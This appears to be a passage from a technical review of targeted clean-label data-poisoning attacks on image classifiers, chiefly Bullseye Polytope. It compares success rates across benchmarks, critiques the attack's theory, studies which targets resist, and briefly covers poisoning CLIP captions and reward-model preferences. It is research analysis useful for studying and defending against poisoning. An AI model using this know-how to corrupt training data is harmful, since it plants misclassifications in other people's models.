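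The attacker crafted five poisons for each car, whether using one, two, three, four, five or ten evenly spaced views of it. The researchers measured success on angles that the attacker had not used. With a frozen extractor, five views gave a success rate of 49.56%, more than 16 points higher than one view. When the victim retrained the whole network, the gain for BP-3x was 12 points. CP can also use averaged views, but with five of them its success rate was 14 points below BP's.

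The car images also test transfer learning somewhat more realistically, because they come from a different source than the networks' pretraining images. With one view and a retrained network, BP succeeded 51% of the time and CP 34%.

Averaging the views weakens the polytope's guarantee. If the average lies in the hull, a classifier that labels every poison "frog" must score "frog" above "automobile" at the average. But the margin there is the mean of the margins at the separate views, which can be positive even when only one of them is, so the classifier may still label the car correctly from the other angles. A view is certain to be mislabelled only if its own vector is also inside the hull, which is more likely if the views lie close together in feature space and the hull extends well beyond their average.

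The test was also fairly easy, because the attacker used five views spaced 72 degrees apart, which put every unseen angle within 36 degrees of one of them. Aghakhani and colleagues also intend the method to handle changes in lighting and other conditions, but this experiment varied only the angle.

### Two theoretical arguments for matching the mean

Aghakhani and colleagues offer two theoretical reasons for aiming at the mean. Neither amounts to a proof.

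One of them draws on *kernel mean embedding*, which represents a probability distribution by the average feature vector of the items drawn from it. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two items are, and each kernel has a corresponding way of turning items into feature vectors, often with infinitely many entries. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016), a review of the method, explains that for *characteristic* kernels, two distributions with the same average must be identical. Aghakhani and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network describes images at least as well as such a kernel does. On this view, BP adjusts the whole distribution of the poisons by adjusting their average feature vector.

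Polynomial kernels lack this property, as *Feature Selection for Discovering Distributional Treatment Effect Modifiers* (2022) notes. A quadratic kernel keeps the mean and variance but loses higher moments such as skewness, so it cannot distinguish distributions that differ only in those. A feature extractor has a similar limitation, because 2,048 averages cannot determine a distribution over all possible images.

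The argument would also lead to an absurd result if the extractor did have the property. With one target, only a distribution that always produces the target would have a mean embedding equal to the target's vector, so every poison would have to be the frog photograph itself. BP is useful because the poisons can match the target's vector on average while differing from the target and from one another.

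The other argument uses *Deep Sets*, a theorem that Zaheer and colleagues published in 2017. It concerns functions of a set, meaning functions whose value does not depend on the order of the items. Under certain conditions, any such function can take the form

$$f(X)=\rho\Big(\sum_{x\in X}\phi(x)\Big)$$

for some pair of functions ρ and φ. Aghakhani and colleagues apply it to the label that the victim's model will give the target, considered as a function of the poisons. Training shuffles its images, so the order of the poisons should not matter. The label would then depend only on the sum of the poisons' vectors, or equivalently on their mean, and an attacker would lose nothing by optimising only that.

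But the theorem guarantees only that some suitable φ exists, and this need not be the victim's feature extractor. *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) explains how the proofs construct φ. If the possible items can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, φ maps item $n$ to $4^{-n}$. The set containing items 1 and 3 then has the sum $4^{-1}+4^{-3}$, which is 0.101 in base 4, and the digits show exactly which items are present. Any function of the set can therefore be computed from the sum. The mean of five feature vectors from an ordinary network does not identify the set's members in this way.

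Wagstaff and colleagues also show that this φ is in general so discontinuous that a neural network could not represent it. In a continuous version of the theorem, φ turns a number into a list of its powers. That version, as restated in *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features* (2023), applies to sets of single numbers, whereas a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers.

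Aghakhani and colleagues concede in an appendix that they have no formal theorem, because their φ may differ from the one that Deep Sets requires. They consider the argument a reasonable approximation if φ is also optimised, because neural networks are so flexible. That reasoning does not apply when the victim freezes the extractor. Aghakhani's 2023 doctoral dissertation, *Machine Learning and Security in Adversarial Settings*, repeats both arguments without strengthening them.

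A more modest reason to care about the mean comes from how training updates the weights. Under the usual training loss, each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of every poison's vector to the weights for "ship". The multiple is proportional to $1-p_j$, where $p_j$ is the probability the classifier currently assigns to poison $j$ being a ship. Early in training these probabilities are often similar, so the poisons' combined contribution points roughly along their mean. If the mean equals the target's vector, this contribution directly raises the target's "ship" score. Later the probabilities diverge, so the poisons' individual positions matter too.

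### What the objective leaves open

Bullseye Polytope's loss does not depend on how far apart the poisons are. It is zero for a triangle of three poisons centred on the target, and also zero if all three sit exactly on the target, where the hull is a single point and leaves no room for error. With $k$ poisons, equal coefficients put the target $1/k$ of the way from each face to the opposite poison, but that distance is small if the polytope is small.

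However, nothing in the objective pushes the poisons together. They start as different photographs, the gradient pulls all their vectors in the same direction, and the perturbation budget limits how far they can move. A filter that deletes training images whose nearest neighbour in feature space has a different label gives indirect evidence of where they end up. On average, it removed 3.18 of BP's five poisons and 4.28 of CP's, so more of BP's poisons had another ship as their nearest neighbour. If that ship was often another poison, BP's poisons may be more tightly clustered than CP's, but the filter's results alone cannot confirm this.

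A larger problem is that the triangle misrepresents the real feature space. Three points can surround a target in two dimensions, but the hull of five poisons has at most four dimensions, so it encloses no volume in a 2,048-dimensional space. *SAGE* still explains BP as surrounding the target and placing it near the hull's centre.

If the victim's network shifts the target in a random direction relative to the poisons, on average only about 0.2% (4/2,048) of the shift's squared length lies within the hull's four dimensions. The rest moves the target perpendicular to the hull, whether it started at the centre or near an edge. Real shifts are not random, so more of the movement may lie within those four dimensions, but distance from the edge can still explain only part of BP's advantage.

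BP also outperformed CP when the attacker knew the victim's feature extractor. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, BP succeeded 85% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 100% on TinyImageNet, compared with 33% and 14% for CP. BP had this large lead even though there was no change of network to push the target outside the polytope.

In both cases, equal weights would also protect the attack against poisons that fail. As in the proof of CP's guarantee, the lead of "ship" over "frog" at the target is a weighted average of the leads at the poisons. Suppose four poisons have a lead of 1 and the victim mislabels the fifth, which has a lead of −1. With equal weights, the lead at the target is $0.8-0.2=0.6$, and the attack succeeds. If the mislabelled poison has a weight of 0.6 and the others have 0.1 each, the lead is $0.4-0.6=-0.2$, and the attack fails.

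Such failures are common. When the attack used five poisons, victims classified only 84.45% of BP's poisons as "ship", so they misclassified nearly one per set on average. This explanation also fits the coefficient experiment, since sets with higher entropy generally depend less on any single poison.

Adding poisons helps for a related reason. In Aghakhani and colleagues' experiments, using more poisons raised the success rate but generally did not lower BP's loss, so the extra poisons were not centring the target any better. The researchers think a larger group is more likely to outnumber the clean frogs near the target.

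## How often does the attack work on models the attacker has never seen?

Bullseye Polytope (BP) succeeds in roughly 40% to 60% of attempts when the attacker crafts the poisons on many networks that closely resemble the victim's, according to Aghakhani and colleagues, who invented the attack. In the independent benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, it succeeds in about 10% of attempts or fewer when the attacker has only one network and the victim uses a different one. The two teams also used different images, pixel limits and training methods, so the gap has several possible causes. Variations on both experiments help to separate them.

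### Many substitutes and a frozen extractor

In the ship and frog experiment, Aghakhani and colleagues tested the poisons for each of 50 frogs on eight victim models, which gives 400 results for each version of the attack. With a frozen extractor, the attacker's 18 substitute models included every victim architecture except ResNet18 and DenseNet121.

Bullseye Polytope's (BP) main result for unseen models is a gain of 7.44 percentage points in attack success over Convex Polytope (CP). The gain is for BP-3x, the version with three dropout draws, and is averaged over the whole course of the attack. BP converges faster than CP, so the average reflects speed as well as final success.

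The results after 800 rounds of crafting are easier to interpret. CP succeeded 37.25% of the time, BP 42.5% and BP-3x 47.25%. Plain BP's lead over CP is 21 of the 400 results, and it could easily be different with other photographs because those results involve only 50 frogs and the same five base images. The difference in running time is much clearer. A full run of 4,000 rounds took 47 minutes for BP and 1,002 minutes for CP.

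### When the victim retrains the extractor

BP's lead was larger in end-to-end transfer learning, where the attacker used 12 substitutes from four architectures and applied the loss at several depths of each network. After 1,500 rounds, BP's average success rate over the eight victims was 18.25 points above CP's, and BP-3x's was 26.75 points above CP's. The researchers stopped both attacks then to save time. CP converges more slowly than BP, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

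Half of the victims had architectures that the attacker had not used. Against MobileNetV2, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, BP scored about 18 points higher than CP, and BP-3x about 24 points higher. Neither CP nor any version of BP transferred to GoogLeNet, the architecture least like the substitutes', so centring the target did not help there. The substitutes in the frozen-extractor experiment included GoogLeNet, so only the end-to-end experiment tests BP against an architecture this unfamiliar.

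### When attacker and victim share no training data

In all these tests, the attacker trained the substitutes on the same images used to train the victim's extractor. Aghakhani and colleagues relaxed this assumption for frozen extractors by giving each side 2,400 images per class instead of 4,800. When half of the attacker's images were also in the victim's set, BP still led CP by 5.82 points and BP-5x led it by 9.27, again averaged over the run. When the two sets shared no images, both attacks succeeded only 20% to 25% of the time, and BP had almost no lead.

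Some of this drop may come from the smaller training sets, which would also have changed the victims' feature extractors. But both sides still drew their images from CIFAR-10, with the same ten classes and style of small photograph. A real attacker who had to guess the victim's pretraining data would probably do worse.

BP's lead may disappear because the victim's feature space is so different that the target ends up far from the polytope, whether it started at the centre or near an edge.

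### More poisons and larger changes

Aghakhani and colleagues also varied the number of poisons and the perturbation budget, using frozen extractors and 800 rounds of crafting.

| Poisons (ε = 0.1) | Success rate | Poisons that victims labelled "ship" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 82.33% |
| 5 | 42.5% | 84.45% |
| 7 | 49.5% | 86.57% |
| 10 | 57.75% | 88.98% |

Each extra poison raises the success rate by less than the one before. Going from three to five poisons added about 7 percentage points per poison, and going from seven to ten added less than 3 per poison. With 25 poisons, the success rate was 75%, but the attacker had altered half of the ship images in the victim's training set.

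With ten poisons, CP had a success rate of 51.25%, which is 6.5 points below BP's. CP took 603 minutes and BP took seven, because fitting CP's coefficients takes longer as the number of poisons grows. BP's speed therefore also helps it succeed more often, since an attacker who can place more poisons has time to craft them.

The perturbation budget has a different effect. Below a certain size it limits the attack severely, and above that size it hardly matters.

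| ε (5 poisons) | Brightness steps out of 255 | Success rate | Poisons that victims labelled "ship" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 3 | 4.5% | 96.05% |
| 0.03 | about 8 | 33% | 82.25% |
| 0.05 | about 13 | 40.43% | 82.87% |
| 0.1 | about 26 | 42.5% | 84.45% |
| 0.2 | 51 | 39.75% | 85.4% |
| 0.3 | about 77 | 43.25% | 86.1% |

When pixel changes are limited to 0.01, victims correctly label nearly all the poisons as ships and still classify the target as a frog. Raising the limit beyond 0.05 gains the attacker nothing, because BP's loss stops falling. Aghakhani and colleagues again attribute the remaining failures to clean frog images close to the target.

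The row for 0.03 is the most relevant for comparison with the benchmark, which allows almost exactly the same change. Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge that BP adds noticeable noise at their usual setting. At 0.03 they found far less distortion, and the attack still succeeded a third of the time.

### The independent benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues built their benchmark because earlier papers had tested attacks under conditions too different to compare. The original experiments on feature collision and CP used 30 and 50 trials, always on the same pretrained models. The benchmark runs 100 trials and draws the target, the poison class and the base images at random for each. A fixed random seed gives every attack the same 100 cases. Random classes make the test slightly harder for BP, because frogs and ships are a fairly favourable pair. Across all 90 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, BP-3x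 averaged 40.83%.

In the CIFAR-10 version, the extractors are trained on CIFAR-100, whose classes differ from CIFAR-10's. The victim fits a linear classifier to 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. The attacker controls 1% of the training set and 10% of the poison class, the same shares as in the ship and frog experiment. The attacker uses one substitute model, a ResNet-18.

The TinyImageNet version pretrains the extractors on 100 classes and trains the victim's classifier on the other 100. It allows 250 poisons, half of the images in the poison class, and gives the attacker one VGG16 network.

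Aghakhani and colleagues later tested Schwarzschild and colleagues' published CIFAR-10 poisons on three more victim models: a ResNet-18 with different weights (a grey-box test), a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-50.

| Victim's extractor | Bullseye Polytope | Convex Polytope | Feature collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| The attacker's own ResNet-18 | 85% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-18 with other weights | 10% | 7% | 6% |
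| ResNet-34 | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| ResNet-50 | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| VGG11 | 9% | 8% | 7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| **TinyImageNet** | | | |
| The attacker's own VGG16 | 100% | 14% | 49% |
| ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2, average | 10.5% | 1% | 2% |

Other researchers have reproduced BP's high success rate against a known extractor. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), a paper on defences, reports that BP succeeded in 86 of the benchmark's 100 cases. In *SAGE*'s tests without a defence, BP succeeded in 95% to 100% of 20 trials at each of three pixel limits, the smallest of which was the benchmark's limit of 8 steps.

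In the grey-box setting, the victim differs from the attacker's network only in its weights, yet the success rate falls from 85% to 10%. Poisons tuned to a single network exploit details of its feature space that another network with the same architecture does not share.

Even 10% overstates the attack's effect, because the victim models would assign some targets to the poison class without any poisoning. Linear classifiers trained on these extractors with 2,500 images label only 75% to 80% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly. If their errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, they would already assign a randomly chosen target to the randomly chosen poison class 2% to 3% of the time. This is much less of a problem in the ship and frog experiment, where the victims were about 92% accurate.

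The benchmark's 100 trials per victim are barely enough to distinguish BP's transfer on CIFAR-10 from a weak attack's. Another attack in the benchmark, designed to plant a backdoor in networks trained from scratch, succeeded only 5% of the time in transfer learning, even on the attacker's own ResNet-18. On the five unseen CIFAR-10 extractors it succeeded 4% to 7% of the time, not far below BP, though the trigger patch it adds to the target may cause some of those errors by itself.

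The TinyImageNet results are better evidence of transfer. With 100 classes, a model rarely assigns a target to the poison class by chance, and BP's 10.5% success rate is well above the 1% and 2% of the older attacks.

### Why the two sets of results differ

The benchmark applies the same pixel limit, datasets and training methods whether or not the attacker knows the victim's weights, so none of these alone can explain why BP's success rate falls from 85% to 10% when the weights are unknown. The attack reached 42.5% without the victim's weights in Aghakhani and colleagues' experiments, most likely because they used 18 substitute models instead of one.

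Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the effect of extra substitutes on the two older attacks. They kept the benchmark's 2,500 images, raised the number of poisons, and crafted them either on one network or on an ensemble of several architectures. These are the success rates on unseen extractors:

| Poisons | Feature collision, one network | Feature collision, ensemble | Convex Polytope, one network | Convex Polytope, ensemble |
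|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 19.5% | 8% | 22% |
| 100 | 5% | 33% | 2.5% | 28% |
| 250 | 17% | 69% | 5% | 37% |

When the attacker used one network, five times as many poisons helped feature collision only a little and did not help CP. With an ensemble, both attacks improved steadily as the number of poisons grew. The bottom row is an extreme case because 250 poisons are all the images in the poison class. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe the ensemble only as several architectures, so some victims may have shared an architecture with it. Even so, using more networks made the attacks between two and eleven times as successful on extractors the attacker did not have.

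Using the ensemble made the attacks less successful on the known extractor, because the poisons had to work in several feature spaces at once. The success rate of feature collision with 250 poisons fell from 93% to 79%, and that of CP fell from 49% to 47%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test BP with an ensemble, and no experiment varies only the number of substitutes BP uses. Xu and colleagues study only white-box attacks, partly because attacks built on substitutes "suffer a severe performance drop", citing this benchmark. The drop is severe with one substitute, but the benchmark's ensemble results show that an attacker with several substitutes can avoid much of it.

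#### The size of the changes

The stricter pixel limit explains only a small part of the gap. With many substitute models, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.03 lowered BP's success rate by 9.5 points, to 33%, still far above the benchmark's black-box results.

Schwarzschild and colleagues measured how this limit and other changes affect the older attacks. They reran each attack in roughly its original setting, then changed one condition at a time. The two columns below are not directly comparable because the original settings differ. Feature collision used 50 poisons against a small network that the victim retrained completely. CP used five against a ResNet-18 with a frozen extractor.

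| Change to the original setting | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Pixels may change by at most 8 steps | 7% | 80% |
| Pretraining on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 | 16% | 100% |
| Augmentation, with the Adam optimiser | 42% | 37% |
| Augmentation, with stochastic gradient descent | 51% | 12% or 19% |
| Victim with an architecture the attacker did not use | 4% | 16% |

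The pixel limit nearly destroyed feature collision but took only 8 points from CP.

The last row suggests that using more substitutes helps. CP succeeded 16% of the time on an unseen MobileNetV2, even though the attacker could change pixels by 0.1 and the victim used neither augmentation nor different pretraining data. CP reached 37.25% in Aghakhani and colleagues' experiment, which allowed equally large changes and used the same number of poisons but had 18 substitutes. The comparison is rough because the target classes and most of the victims differed.

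#### Two kinds of overlapping data

The victim's pretraining images may overlap with those used for later training, as they did in the older experiments. Removing this overlap weakened feature collision but raised CP's success rate from 88% to 100%. An extractor that never learned to separate frogs from ships may place them closer together, which would make the attack easier. BP also remained effective without the overlap in the car experiment.

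The attack's success can also depend on whether the attacker's pretraining images overlap with the victim's. Removing this overlap reduced BP's success rate to between 20% and 25% in Aghakhani and colleagues' test. Zhu and colleagues had likewise concluded that transfer can depend on the substitute models' training data. A lack of overlap cannot explain the low rates in the benchmark, where the attacker's network and the victims' all learn from the same pretraining images. Giving the attacker different images would probably lower those rates further.

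#### Optimiser and augmentation

Both older attacks did much worse against victims trained with augmentation (random flips and crops) and stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The table gives two figures for CP because the paper's main text reports 19% and its appendix reports 12% for the same test.

The appendix also partly separates the effects of the two changes. With augmentation added and Adam still the optimiser, the success rates had already fallen to 42% and 37%. Augmentation therefore accounted for most of the drop in both attacks, although the feature collision test also added data normalisation, a rescaling of the inputs. Switching the optimiser to SGD then lowered CP's success rate further. Feature collision's rate rose by 9 points, which could be chance in 100 trials.

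Schwarzschild and colleagues made these changes in pretraining, so they altered the feature extractor. Augmentation raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87% to 95%. A network that separates the classes better may make it harder for the attacker to move a ship's features towards a frog's, which would explain why the attacks became less successful even though the attacker still knew the weights.

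BP still succeeded 85% of the time in the benchmark when the attacker had the extractor, even though the benchmark combines SGD, augmentation, a limit of 8 steps and separate pretraining data. These conditions may reduce BP's transfer to unseen networks, but nobody appears to have tested their effects separately.

### Newer feature extractors

The victims in all these experiments are convolutional networks with designs from 2018 or earlier. Many practitioners now start from vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, or from CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. No published work appears to have tested BP against either. *SAGE*, published in 2026, still uses ResNet-18 and VGG-16 as victims.

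The closest experiments use other attacks. In an undergraduate thesis, Peery (2023) attacked DeiT, a vision transformer, while it was being trained to classify images from CIFAR-10 and similar datasets. He used a variant of gradient matching that also chooses which images to poison, and found that restricting the changes to a few patches of each image weakened the attack considerably. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao et al., 2025) poisoned the captions in CLIP's pretraining data and reached success rates of up to 95.83%. That attack corrupts the extractor during pretraining, whereas BP corrupts what the victim trains on top of a clean extractor.

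*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes a feature-collision attack on reward models, which learn from human preferences and then steer image generators towards pictures that people like. The attacker alters an image by at most 8 brightness steps so that its features resemble those of a different image, then pairs it with a worse picture and lets annotators choose between them. In a blind study, annotators preferred the altered image in 91.67% of 120 pairs. Those choices gave it the label the attacker wanted, without the attacker changing any labels.

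A modern extractor could make BP easier or harder. If the attacker correctly guesses which public model a victim has frozen, the attack is white-box, and BP succeeded 85% to 100% of the time in white-box tests on older networks. An attacker unsure which model the victim uses could craft poisons on several candidates together, and the benchmark's ensemble results suggest that the attack would still work, though less often. But modern extractors are trained on far larger and more varied collections than CIFAR-100, and no one has tested how easily small pixel changes can move this attack's poisons through their feature spaces.

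## Which images are easy to attack, and which resist?

Images that a network learns early in training and keeps classifying correctly tend to be the hardest to attack. In *Not All Samples Are Equal*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that Bullseye Polytope (BP) succeeded in 49.8% of attempts on the images their network learned most reliably and 94.7% on those it learned least reliably. Success also depends on the poison class, since the same photograph may be easier to get misclassified as a truck than as an aeroplane.

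### Clean neighbours

Aghakhani and colleagues blamed BP's failures mainly on clean frogs close to the target in the victim's feature space.

The mathematics of a linear classifier makes this plausible. Suppose the victim freezes the extractor and trains the last layer by plain gradient descent, starting from zero weights. Ignoring the constants $b_c$, the lead of "ship" over "frog" at the target's vector $t$ is then a sum over all the training images:

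$$d(t)=\sum_i a_i\,\phi(x_i)\cdot t$$

The coefficient $a_i$ is positive for every ship and negative for every frog, and its magnitude is larger for images that the classifier was slow to fit. Each image shifts the target's score toward its own class, and the shift is larger if its vector is closely aligned with the target's. The poisons shift the score strongly toward "ship", but a clean frog next to the target shifts it just as strongly toward "frog".

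Adding poisons adds votes for "ship", but a larger perturbation budget doesn't affect the nearby frogs. This fits the earlier finding that BP improved with more poisons but not with pixel changes above 0.05. The evidence is still indirect, because Aghakhani and colleagues did not repeat the attack with the nearby frogs removed from the training set.

An older experiment also suggests that outliers are easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues targeted the 50 aeroplane images that their network classified correctly but with the least confidence, reasoning that these lie far from other images of their class. When the victim retrained every layer, attacks with 50 poisons succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 53% for random targets. They ran only 30 trials for each random-target setting, so the 17-point gap could be due to chance.

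### Ninety pairs of classes

Aghakhani and colleagues ran BP-3x on all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, using frozen extractors, to see whether frog to ship was a typical pair. They attacked five targets per pair on eight victims, which gives 40 results for each pair and 360 for each row or column of their table. The overall success rate was 40.83%.

| Class | Success rate when it is the target's true class | Success rate when it is the poison class |
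|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 41.1% | 16.4% |
| Automobile | 43.1% | 36.7% |
| Bird | 41.1% | 35.8% |
| Cat | 32.8% | 56.7% |
| Deer | 43.9% | 24.4% |
| Dog | 40.0% | 41.4% |
| Frog | 43.3% | 41.4% |
| Horse | 42.8% | 46.4% |
| Ship | 37.5% | 51.1% |
| Truck | 42.8% | 58.1% |

(The paper prints 142 successes for automobile as the poison class, but the individual results add up to 132, the number used here.)

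The poison class affected success far more than the target's true class did. Poisons made from truck images succeeded 22 to 26 times out of 40 against each of the other nine classes, while those made from aeroplane images never succeeded more than ten times against any class. In the main experiment, all the poisons came from the same five ship photographs. If this test also used five fixed photographs per class, some of the difference could come from those photographs rather than the classes themselves.

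Attacks meant to get frogs classified as ships succeeded most often, in 35 of 40 attempts, while attacks meant to get ships classified as frogs never succeeded. That failure is hard to explain, because the same five ships were misclassified as trucks 23 times and as cats 24 times, and frog poisons succeeded at least 15 times against every other class.

Five targets are too few to judge a pair of classes. When Aghakhani and colleagues attacked 50 frogs, including the five from the table, BP-3x caused them to be classified as ships 47.25% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the five alone. If those five gave the same results both times, the success rate on the other 45 was about 43%, close to the average for all pairs.

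Schwarzschild and colleagues also checked whether the original papers had chosen classes that were easy to attack, and found no sign of this in their white-box tests. Convex Polytope succeeded 83% of the time on its original pair, frogs and ships, and 88% on random pairs, a difference small enough to be chance. Feature collision succeeded 80% of the time on its original pair, aeroplanes and frogs, and 92% on random pairs.

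### Measuring how easily a network learns an image

Xu and colleagues wanted to predict which individual images are vulnerable without attacking any of them. Their main measure is *ergodic prediction accuracy* (EPA). They train a network on clean data several times from different starting weights, check its prediction for the target after every epoch (one pass through the training data), and count how often it is right:

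$$\text{EPA}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t\}$$

Here $f_{m,n}$ is the network after epoch $n$ of run $m$, $y_t$ is the target's true class, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. Suppose we train the network in two runs of five epochs each, and it classifies a frog correctly after the last four epochs of the first run and the last two of the second. The frog's EPA is 6/10, or 0.6, although both finished networks classify it correctly. For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used 100 runs of 40 epochs, or 4,000 predictions per image.

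*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect that images needing more examples to learn are easier to attack. It conjectures that if the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean images to classify a given test image correctly, no defence can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisons in a training set of $N$ images. With 50,000 training images, and ignoring constant factors, a defence could tolerate at most about 1,000 poisons for a test image that takes 50 examples to learn, and about ten for one that takes 5,000. This is only an upper limit on how well any defence can do, so easily learned images are not necessarily safe.

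For transfer learning, Xu and colleagues used a set-up close to Schwarzschild and colleagues' white-box benchmark on CIFAR-10. They measured the network's confidence in correct predictions instead of counting them. From each class, they took the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest, keeping only those that every clean run classified correctly by the end of training.

| Success rate | High-EPA targets | Low-EPA targets |
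|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope | 49.8% | 94.7% |
| Feature collision | 1.2% | 28.4% |

BP's 85% success rate on the benchmark's random targets lies between its two success rates here. BP succeeded about half the time even on the most resistant images, so they are harder to attack, but not safe, when the attacker has the extractor.

Xu and colleagues also ran 72,000 attacks on networks trained from scratch, using gradient matching, an attack designed for that setting. One car with an EPA of 0.9988 was assigned another class in 22% of attempts, a car with 0.6775 in 90%, and a car with 0.0275 in 99%. Clean networks almost never recognised the last car as a car, so it is a poor example of a successful attack. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of target and poison class, at least one network trained on clean data already gave the target the label the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues excluded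 these combinations from a later analysis but apparently not from this comparison. Including them would exaggerate the vulnerability of low-EPA images.

A network's final confidence is a poor substitute for EPA in predicting whether an attack will succeed. Among aeroplanes that the attacker wanted labelled "bird", the attack succeeded 46.8% of the time on a group with an average EPA of 0.9955, and 90.5% of the time on a group with an average of 0.9249. Yet the finished network was slightly more confident about the second group, at 99.99% against 99.85%.

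### How well does it predict ordinary images?

The CIFAR-10 tests compare only the top and bottom 5% of each class, so they provide little information about the images in between. Xu's team revised the paper in 2026 under a new title and added a fairer test on 200 random aeroplane images. EPA's correlation with success was −0.511 for BP and −0.144 for gradient matching, so it accounted for about 26% of the variation in BP's success and 2% in gradient matching's.

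Classes that are hard to classify are not always easy to attack. Cats are the hardest CIFAR-10 class for Xu and colleagues' network to classify, and among the easiest to attack with gradient matching. In Aghakhani and colleagues' table, cats were the hardest class to attack, though that result is based on five cat images.

The revision also reports tests on VGG-13, another architecture. BP, used here on networks trained from scratch, never succeeded against high-EPA targets. With two different poison classes, it succeeded 3.1% and 0% of the time on medium-EPA targets, and 68.8% and 65.6% of the time on low-EPA targets. Gradient matching succeeded 96.9% and 78.1% of the time on medium-EPA targets, but only 9.4% and 21.9% of the time on high-EPA targets. These rates are consistent with only four targets per group and eight training runs per target.

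Adding poisons raised success on hard targets only modestly. The revision tested gradient matching on ten CIFAR-10 targets from each extreme of EPA. On the high-EPA targets, which were harder to attack, raising the poison fraction from 1% to 5% (2,500 poisons) increased success from 63.8% to 72.5%, with a peak of 77.5% at 2%. On the low-EPA targets, a fraction of 0.1% (50 poisons) achieved 70% success, close to the 5% result on the high-EPA targets.

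The revision concludes that how hard an attack is depends largely on the target, but this holds better when the poisoned fraction is above 1% than when it is below. In a separate test on dogs, attack success on high-EPA targets fell from 96.3% to 26.3% as the poisoned fraction dropped from 1% to 0.1%.

The paper's two versions report conflicting results on TinyImageNet, although both took targets from the same class, used the same two poison classes and poisoned 0.05% of the training set.

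| Attack and poison class | 2025: high EPA | 2025: low EPA | 2026: high EPA | 2026: low EPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, class 1 | 18.8% | 81.2% | 65.6% | 25.0% |
| Bullseye Polytope, class 1 | 3.1% | 78.1% | 71.9% | 34.4% |
| Gradient matching, class 2 | 53.1% | 100% | 78.1% | 53.1% |
| Bullseye Polytope, class 2 | 34.4% | 78.1% | 59.4% | 75.0% |

In the first version, the team took its results as confirmation that EPA works. In the revision, high-EPA targets were easier to attack in three of the four comparisons, and the team concluded that EPA is unreliable on this dataset. They suspect that the models underfit with only 500 images per class, so predictions fluctuate too much during training to be informative. Underfitting alone cannot explain why the same test gave the opposite result in the first version. With about four images in each group, the choice of images may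 affect the result more than EPA does.

### Measures that depend on the poison class

EPA gives an image one score, whatever the attacker wants it to become. Xu and colleagues propose two further measures that take the poison class $y_p$ into account. The first, *poisoning distance*, asks how large a single training step would have to be to give the target the wrong label:

$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\ f(x_t;\,w_c-\eta g)=y_p\},\qquad g=\nabla_w\,\ell(x_t,y_p;\,w_c)$$

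Here $w_c$ are the weights of a clean network and $g$ is the gradient of its loss when the target is labeled $y_p$. δ is a step size, despite its name, so the weights move a distance of δ times the length of $g$.

Suppose a linear classifier with two classes, frog and ship, is almost certain the target is a frog, with the frog score ahead by 6. The target's feature vector has squared length 30. A step of size η raises the ship score by about 30η and lowers the frog score by the same amount, so the lead disappears at $\eta=6/60=0.1$. A binary search finds δ for a deep network in much the same way, without any retraining.

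The second measure is a lower bound on the number of poisons relative to clean images. It comes from *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, which asks when poisoned training can end at a chosen set of weights $w_p$. Training settles only where the pulls of the clean and poisoned images cancel out. Each poison can pull only so hard in the relevant direction, so too few of them cannot balance the clean data. For $c$ classes, the poisons must number at least τ times the clean images, where

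$$\tau=\max\left\{\frac{\langle w_p,\,g(D_c)\rangle}{W((c-1)/e)},\,0\right\}$$

The numerator is the inner product of the chosen weights and the average gradient of the clean data at those weights. $W$ is the Lambert function, the inverse of $we^w$. Xu and colleagues print the constant as $W(c-1/e)$, which does not match the two-class result, $W(1/e)$, but this does not affect how τ ranks images in the same dataset. With ten classes the constant is about 1.10, so an inner product of 0.0022 gives a τ of 0.002, or about 100 poisons for 50,000 clean images.

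Xu and colleagues choose $w_p$ by taking the single step that defines δ. The bound is useful for ranking targets, but it applies only to those weights, so an attack that reaches different weights may succeed with fewer poisons than the bound.

One test of the two measures compared the easiest and hardest poison class for each of the ten true classes. Both δ and τ were higher for the hardest poison class in eight of the ten cases. But the averages differed by less than the spread among individual images. For aeroplanes, δ was 0.119 ± 0.042 for the hardest poison class and 0.105 ± 0.030 for the easiest. Among images with similar EPA, δ and τ separated easy targets from hard ones better than EPA did. All these tests used gradient matching on networks trained from scratch, so they do not show whether either measure predicts BP's success against a frozen extractor.

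### Average, hardest or easiest?

Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing attacks on random targets and classes, so that one lucky pair doesn't make an attack look better than it is. Xu's team replies that an average over random targets overstates how well an attack works on the hardest ones, and recommends reporting success on those. That is a good test of whether an attacker can get any chosen image misclassified. A retailer who wants one particular email from a competitor marked as spam can't switch to an easier target if that email is hard to attack.

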